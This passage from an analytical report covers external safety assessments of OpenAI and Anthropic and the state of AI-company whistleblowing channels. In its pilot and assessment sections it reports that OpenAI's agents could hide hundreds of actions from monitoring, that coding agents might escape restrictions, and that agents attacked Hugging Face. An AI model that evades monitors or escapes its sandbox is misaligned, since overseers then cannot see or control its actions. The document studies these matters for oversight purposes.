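The third recommendation was to protect open discussion between OpenAI's safety researchers and outside organisations, and to state clearly how employees may work with them. OpenAI replied that spirited debates happened every day, that it would continue to forgive good-faith mistakes, and that many of its researchers already worked productively with outside groups. It did not publish the rules the three had asked for. Clear rules would have been the easiest of the recommendations to carry out, and would have helped OpenAI defend any later dismissal.

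Wang wrote that OpenAI's leaders were claiming to agree with the letter and added, "Let's see how that pans out." Neither the board nor any of the three bodies is known to have replied publicly.

### The July pilot

OpenAI had tried embedded evaluation before Altman made his promise. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test the system that monitors OpenAI's own agents. This was separate from the Hugging Face investigation, for which METR's team had six days on site. The two researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reported on 22 October that they worked under escort, on devices that stayed on the premises.

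In the pilot, the researchers found that agents could have hidden hundreds of their actions from monitoring, and that OpenAI's coding agents might have been able to escape security restrictions and act with all of their users' permissions. OpenAI said it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not checked the fixes.

OpenAI received a 61-page report. The public got a broad summary, from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it removed. Readers therefore cannot tell whether a missing passage would have helped an attacker or embarrassed OpenAI.

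### The agreements of November 2026

On 16 November OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had made agreements with four organisations. The table draws on the terms that the commentator thezvi quoted from OpenAI's and Apollo's announcements.

| Assessor | Task | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
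| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards) | METR sets its own priorities within that run; a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, awaits agreement on its scope |
| Transluce | Examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with a follow-up of about eight weeks intended for early 2027; Transluce cannot publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |
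| Goodfire | Study models' internal workings to monitor training and correct faults | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings published |

OpenAI called this "deep access" and said assessors could use some of the same resources as its own researchers, including source code, training data and unfinished models. Apollo, for example, will receive training data and records of behaviour that OpenAI's monitors flagged, and will check whether training rewarded models for subverting their developers.

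Critics compared the agreements with the "employee-like access" Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal chat. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), she said that employees "help you find your blind spots". Assessors can request a document only if they know or suspect it exists, and casual conversation is one of the main ways to find out.

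Apollo's team may talk to staff whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. A worried engineer would therefore have to reveal herself to her employer to speak to an assessor. After the dismissals of Korbak, Wang and Balesni, some engineers would probably decide against it.

Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a weekend. Apollo can report the shutdown if it finds the gap in the logs. If it can't find the gap and OpenAI declines to confirm the claim, Apollo may say that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions, but it cannot tell readers about the monitor.

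Apollo has better terms on redactions than METR and Redwood had in the summer. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information but not findings that are merely unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI may also withhold information from Apollo, citing technical difficulty, security or intellectual property. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the terms the magazine criticised come from the assessors' own announcements.

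In October, METR had proposed that evaluators should ideally have access to a company's code and infrastructure comparable to an employee's. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assignment was narrower than that proposal, which involved a broad survey of misbehaviour. Thezvi also pointed out that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. He thought Goodfire's task looked like contract work. He still welcomed the agreements as valuable investigations by credible groups.

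OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to meet staff who are not on the approved list. OpenAI also linked the agreements to the White House accord it had signed in September, which required it to accept independent assessments of its safety controls. The agreements plausibly meet that commitment, but Altman's promise went further. Korbak called the promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wanted to walk back quietly.

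OpenAI has therefore partly followed the letter's first recommendation. It did not use the researchers' dismissal to end its work with METR, as they had feared. The engagement also grew substantially, from two people for three weeks to six people for four months. But the assignments are temporary and the interviewees are approved, so METR still lacks the ongoing, employee-like access that the letter recommended.

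The dismissals probably did not cause the narrow terms. Balesni wrote that during his last week at OpenAI he saw auditors negotiating over small improvements in access, and that the access already sounded nowhere near what Altman had promised. If so, OpenAI was limiting the evaluators before the three had left. Their departure may still have mattered, because the company lost employees who were arguing for wider access while the contracts were being written.

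### Anthropic's arrangement with METR

Altman had made his promise in response to Anthropic's, and Anthropic came closer to keeping its own. In mid-October it announced that METR's staff would have "employee-like access", including hardware, office space and internal tools and systems. It told employees to share information with METR unless the information fell into an excluded category, Hindustan Times reported. An Anthropic engineer can therefore assume that a conversation is allowed by default, whereas Apollo's assessors at OpenAI need approval for each person they interview. Anthropic's rule also specifies what staff may tell an evaluator, which the dismissed researchers thought OpenAI had left open.

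One of the excluded categories is model architectures, which Anthropic said carried a high risk of leaking. This matters for monitorability because the researchers most feared a change of architecture. METR could still test whether a model's written reasoning matches its behaviour, but Anthropic's staff could not tell it that the next model would write down less of its reasoning. METR might learn of the change only after Anthropic had trained the model.

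Companies have some grounds for caution. Reuters reported that they feared evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals, and people move between these organisations. Greenblatt has since joined METR, and Balesni came to OpenAI from Apollo and Korbak from Anthropic. An evaluator with access to several companies' designs would also be an attractive target for thieves. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for publicly available models and later probed its public systems, though it believed they had obtained nothing sensitive.

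It is not yet clear how well Anthropic's arrangement works. The description comes from the company, and METR began publishing reviews of Anthropic's risk reports in 2025, long before the agreement, so those reviews provide little evidence about the new access. A better test will be whether METR finds and publishes something that Anthropic would have preferred to keep private.

### Responses and legal action

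Wang called on OpenAI's employees to "take a stand now" and wrote that the three were not the first people the company had pushed out in suspicious circumstances. (OpenAI had dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024 over an alleged leak, which he disputed.) Staff are not known to have protested collectively in response. They had less reason to organise than in November 2023, when nearly all of them had money at stake and an offer of work elsewhere. They also knew too little about the investigation to judge whether their colleagues had broken the rules.

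Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that the dismissals caught lawmakers' attention, but no formal inquiry is known. The three researchers are not known to have sued by December 2026. Whistleblower law might not help them much, since California's SB 53 protects certain reports to officials and managers, but not conversations with an outside evaluator.

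California sued OpenAI on 16 November, the day the company announced its assessors. The suit concerns the Hugging Face attack, not the dismissals. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and he blames a culture that puts growth before safety, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has found. Bonta also accuses the company of answering his subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. If the court orders OpenAI to produce more, the records could show how its managers treated safety staff that summer, including two of the people who had investigated the attack.

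## Safety concerns raised inside the companies

California's lawsuit may show how OpenAI's managers treated warnings from staff. Until then, outsiders have to rely on the companies' published policies and on a few cases that reached reporters, usually after internal warnings had failed.

### Who receives a report

OpenAI published a three-page whistleblowing policy in October 2024 and replaced it with a 13-page version in January 2026. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) separates misconduct from AI safety concerns. Misconduct mainly means a breach of law or company policy. A safety concern is any good-faith worry that the technology could harm people.

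OpenAI staff can report misconduct to a manager, human resources, the legal or compliance team, or a hotline called the Integrity Line. An investigator then interviews those involved and tries to establish whether anyone broke a rule. The company aims to acknowledge a report within two business days and give an update within 30 days. It may tell the board's Audit Committee if the allegation is serious.

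OpenAI wants staff to raise safety concerns first in ordinary discussions about research and product launches. An employee whose concern remains unresolved can go to Compliance or the Integrity Line. Compliance consults experts on the subject and asks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. It can then close the matter or pass it to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI does not consider this review a formal investigation.

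Suppose an engineer reports that her team is launching a model after too few tests. If Compliance finds that the responsible executive knew about the missing tests and approved the launch anyway, it can close her report without deciding whether the executive was right. This limit is understandable, because compliance staff are poorly placed to overrule researchers on a technical question, but the process does little for her if she thinks the executive's judgement is the problem. The policy gives her no direct route to the directors, although SB 53 requires large developers to share reports from their anonymous channels with directors each quarter.

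The Integrity Line accepts anonymous reports. OpenAI says it cannot access the metadata that would identify the sender, but it can exchange messages with her through the system. Anonymity works well when many colleagues might have raised the same concern, but if only four people knew about the missing tests, her description alone could identify her.

Staff may also report to regulators, law enforcement or Congress without telling OpenAI first. They don't have the same freedom to go to the press, except in the limited cases that EU law protects. The policy also lists using unapproved communication channels as misconduct, which was one of the issues in the 2026 dismissals.

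Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* lists three channels for staff: an emergency system for harmful uses of its services, a forum for suggesting safety improvements, and an anonymous channel for reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a German nonprofit project that supports people who raise concerns at AI companies, reviewed the policy behind the anonymous channel. Reports go through software from an outside company, NAVEX, to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer. Reports about the officer can go to the board instead, but the board includes Anthropic's chief executive, so they may not reach anyone outside management, depending on which director handles them.

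Anthropic's published policy covers only breaches of its scaling rules. An employee who thinks those rules permit something dangerous has no breach to report and would have to use the forum or speak to a manager.

In its statement to the BBC, quoted in Financial Express' *Google DeepMind staff resign over AI deals with US military*, Google mentioned its dedicated channels for concerns but did not say who receives the reports. In January 2026, AIWI still listed Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI among the companies that had not published a whistleblowing policy. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how Google would handle a warning about a model, or when Alphabet's directors would hear of it.

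### Aschenbrenner's memo

In 2023 a hacker got into an online forum where OpenAI employees discussed their work, and stole details about the design of the company's technology. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked*, reported that executives told the staff and the board that April. The executives did not tell the public, because the hacker had taken no customer data, and did not tell the police, because they thought he had no link to a foreign government.

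Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, thought the company was too relaxed about the danger that China could infiltrate it and study its technology. He warned of this in a memo called "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab". He shared the memo with some of the directors later the same year, according to *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, a Reuters investigation carried by NDTV.

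SweClockers' *Open AI hackat* reported that OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024 for leaking internal information, and that he called this reason politically motivated. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the supposed leak was a planning document he had sent to three outside researchers for comments, after removing anything sensitive. He also said the company had told him the memo was a major reason it dismissed him rather than warning him.

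OpenAI spokesperson Liz Bourgeois said that the company appreciated his raising concerns and that the concerns had not led to his departure (Portfolio, *Hiába takargatták, fény derült az OpenAI kényes titkára*, 2024).

Both accounts could be partly true. Sending the document may have broken OpenAI's rules, and managers who resented the memo may have applied those rules more strictly to Aschenbrenner than to others. OpenAI has not published the evidence that would settle this. Aschenbrenner had raised his warning at the highest level of the company, and he no longer worked there a few months later.

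### The security warnings that Reuters reported

Others at OpenAI had complained before Aschenbrenner. Five people told Reuters that staff had been raising security concerns with the company's leaders and directors since before it launched ChatGPT in late 2022. Some came to believe that management cared more about keeping pace with competitors.

One complaint was that anyone with access to OpenAI's shared code repository could read the details of many projects unrelated to their own work. The repository was large and confusing, which may once have deterred thieves, but AI agents can now search it quickly. Another complaint was that OpenAI did not regularly check the security of the sandboxes where researchers test new models.

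OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict controls, and that the shared repository does not contain its models' weights. It also said it now reviews its internal tools regularly.

The largest known response came in August 2026, when Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive, moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security work. By then OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and in July researchers at the security company Hacktron AI had used an Anthropic model to break into employees' ChatGPT accounts and reach the shared repository. Staff had complained for years, but Sottiaux moved the engineers within weeks of these incidents, so the incidents were probably the main cause. The earlier complaints may have helped OpenAI decide what to fix first.

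DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a reprint from The New York Times, reports that two employees emailed top executives months before the Hugging Face attack to warn that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that testing had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time. The employees said that OpenAI added no security measures.

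These emails are better evidence than the recollections of former staff, because the newspaper saw them and the employees wrote them before anyone knew what would happen. They do not show that more monitoring would have stopped the attack. Reporters are also much more likely to hear about a warning that came true than about one that did not. OpenAI responded that it takes reports of security problems seriously and has internal channels for them.

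### Kirsch's disclosure at Google

Andreas Kirsch raised the same complaint about Google DeepMind's lifetime ban on criticism first inside the company and then in public, which allows an unusually direct comparison of the two approaches. By his account, his formal disclosure in September 2026 achieved nothing, but nine days after he went public, Google promised not to enforce the clause.

The comparison is imperfect, because by then Google had already had several weeks to consider the clause, and Sofia Liguori spoke out the same day. Going public also let colleagues with the same clause join in, which they could not have done while he was complaining privately.

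### Evidence on how well the channels work

Before OpenAI revised its Raising Concerns Policy, AIWI assessed it against the EU's whistleblower directive and Transparency International's guidelines, with help from lawyers and academics. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) judged that the revised policy at least partly met eight of AIWI's 13 recommendations, including three of the five AIWI considered critical. It called the revised policy the most comprehensive at any frontier AI company.

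AIWI still found no right of appeal and no clear sign that Compliance was independent of executives. It also doubted that employees could enforce the promise of no retaliation in court unless a statute already protected them. AIWI assessed a document, so its findings don't show how OpenAI treats the people who use the system.

A separate rating, AIWI's *AI Companies*, covers only how much six companies disclose. OpenAI alone got credit for publishing a policy, although the accompanying text does not mention Anthropic's policy and may predate it. None of the six published outcomes, such as how many reports led to a change or how many of the people who made reports later left. Those figures would be the most useful evidence about any reporting channel.

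The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, surveyed the companies for its *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), asking, for example, whether staff could report pressure to suppress a safety concern. The companies answered for themselves, and the institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) notes that the Chinese developer Z.ai skipped the section. One company that AIWI asked to publish its whistleblowing policy sent a cease-and-desist letter instead. In Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, declined to name the company.

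Evidence from employees is more limited. AIWI interviewed current and former staff and contractors, and reported that a large share did not know or understand their company's system for raising concerns. One respondent to its anonymous survey expected "subtle, indirect consequences" for using the official channels, but not dismissal. AIWI gives no sample size for the interviews or the survey, and people who distrust their employer may be more willing to talk to a whistleblower charity.

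AIWI planned to screen out impostors from its survey of AI insiders by asking questions that only someone working at these companies could answer. Respondents do not have to name their employer, which will make it harder to compare companies.

Research on other industries has larger samples. In 2021 the US Securities and Exchange Commission reported that three-quarters of the recipients of its whistleblower awards had first tried to raise the problem inside their organisation. AIWI also cites a finding that internal whistleblowers account for more than 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws, and suggests that reporting internally may increase the risk. The figure doesn't establish that, because if nearly everyone reports internally first, nearly everyone who suffers retaliation will have done so too, whichever route is safer.

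A 2020 George Washington University study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed American companies found that companies with more reports paid fewer and smaller government fines and faced fewer serious lawsuits. Reporting may have let managers fix problems early. But well-run companies may both encourage reports and break fewer laws, so reporting may not have caused the difference.

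In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales traced who had exposed alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees were one of the most important groups, alongside the media and industry regulators. Many of the employees whose names became known said they had lost their jobs or responsibilities. Employees came forward more often in health care, where a whistleblower can receive part of the money the government recovers.

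These findings apply only partly to AI, where the decision that worries a researcher is often lawful. The researcher usually cannot expect a reward for speaking up, and there may be no regulator with the power to act on the concern. But a good AI researcher can probably find another job more easily than most of the employees in the study could.

### Letters and internal reports compared

| | Internal report | Open letter |
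|---|---|---|
| Speed | A manager can fix a simple fault the same day, but has no deadline for a hard decision | Organisers may need weeks to agree on a text, but leaders often reply within days |
| Detail | Can include code, test results and names | Usually leaves out confidential evidence |
| Confidentiality | Keeps secrets inside the company | Lets outsiders judge the claim, and may expose secrets |
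| Risk to the person | Falls on one person, who may be anonymous | Spread among the signatories, whose names are often public |
| Power | Depends on whether the recipient agrees | Comes from staff, customers, reporters and officials |

Lack of detail is a drawback of open letters. When the Right to Warn letter appeared in 2024, Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticized the signatories for calling OpenAI reckless while giving few details. The two employees who emailed OpenAI's executives about monitoring could be specific, but the executives had already decided that speed mattered more.

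Under American law, whether it is safer for an employee to raise a concern inside the company or outside it depends on what she has found. The Supreme Court ruled in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018) that the Dodd-Frank Act does not protect an employee from retaliation if she reports a securities violation only to her employer. She must first report it to the Securities and Exchange Commission. SB 53 protects some reports to managers but does not explicitly protect public letters. AIWI recommends that people consult their own lawyer before they escalate a serious concern.

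Any comparison of results favours open letters over internal reports, because successful internal reports are almost never made public. If an engineer reports a broken monitor and her manager promptly repairs it, neither has a reason to tell a newspaper. In most of the technology cases that AIWI has collected, people first spoke up inside the company and went outside after that failed. A collection of public cases would almost inevitably show this pattern, because it leaves out most concerns that were resolved internally. Some letters also go unrecorded because organisers give up before they have enough signatures to publish, but a published letter leaves a record whether or not it works.

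The Aschenbrenner, Reuters and Kirsch cases show that internal channels can fail on serious matters, but not how often they do. Estimating the failure rate would require a company to publish how many safety reports it received and what it did about them.

### Public pressure and the case for confidentiality

Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, wants more employees of AI companies to object "loudly and clearly", and sometimes to resign and speak publicly. He thinks such pressure has achieved a lot with modest effort. He argues that many people in these companies want to do the right thing, and that managers fear losing staff who conclude that they work for the "bad guys". He also expects AI to advance too fast for legislators to deal with each problem in time.

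One of Wiblin's examples is a draft federal bill that Anthropic had circulated privately. Under the draft, the federal government could halt a model's training only if the Commerce Secretary persuaded a single court in Washington that the risk was imminent. Each order would expire after 45 days. The draft would also have overridden much of the states' AI legislation. After the draft leaked and critics attacked it, Anthropic said it would rewrite the part about state laws, and Dario Amodei admitted the company could have handled the matter better. Wiblin thought the promised changes were too small and urged Anthropic's staff to keep up the pressure.

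The episode supports his view that publicity can lead a company to change, at least partly. It is weaker evidence that pressure from staff can do so, because he describes an online backlash and does not say what employees contributed.

OpenAI (2026) defends confidentiality by distinguishing raising a concern from revealing a trade secret, and by arguing that its technology matters to national security. Theft is a real risk. In October 2026 American prosecutors charged Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer at the time, with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. According to a court filing, he was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who was trying to recruit him for a new AI venture.

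Public pressure can also damage the internal debate that early warnings depend on. Managers who expect leaks share less with their staff, as Google's managers did after the protests over Maven and Dragonfly. Kirsch's experience suggests that internal channels sometimes work poorly without publicity, which would make this damage matter more.

The OpenAI staff who worried about security wanted fewer colleagues to have access to sensitive work. If OpenAI follows that advice fully, fewer people will be able to notice a skipped test or an unmonitored model, and anyone who reports one anonymously will be easier to identify. Restricting access therefore makes it more important that someone outside the project can examine concerns.

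Wiblin's argument is strongest for matters that staff can criticise without revealing how a model works, such as a draft bill or a contract. Confidentiality is easiest to justify for technical evidence that a rival or an attacker could use. An employee with a technical concern can use AIWI's Third Opinion service to ask independent experts questions anonymously, without disclosing confidential information. The experts can tell her whether her concern makes sense in general, but they cannot check what her company has done.
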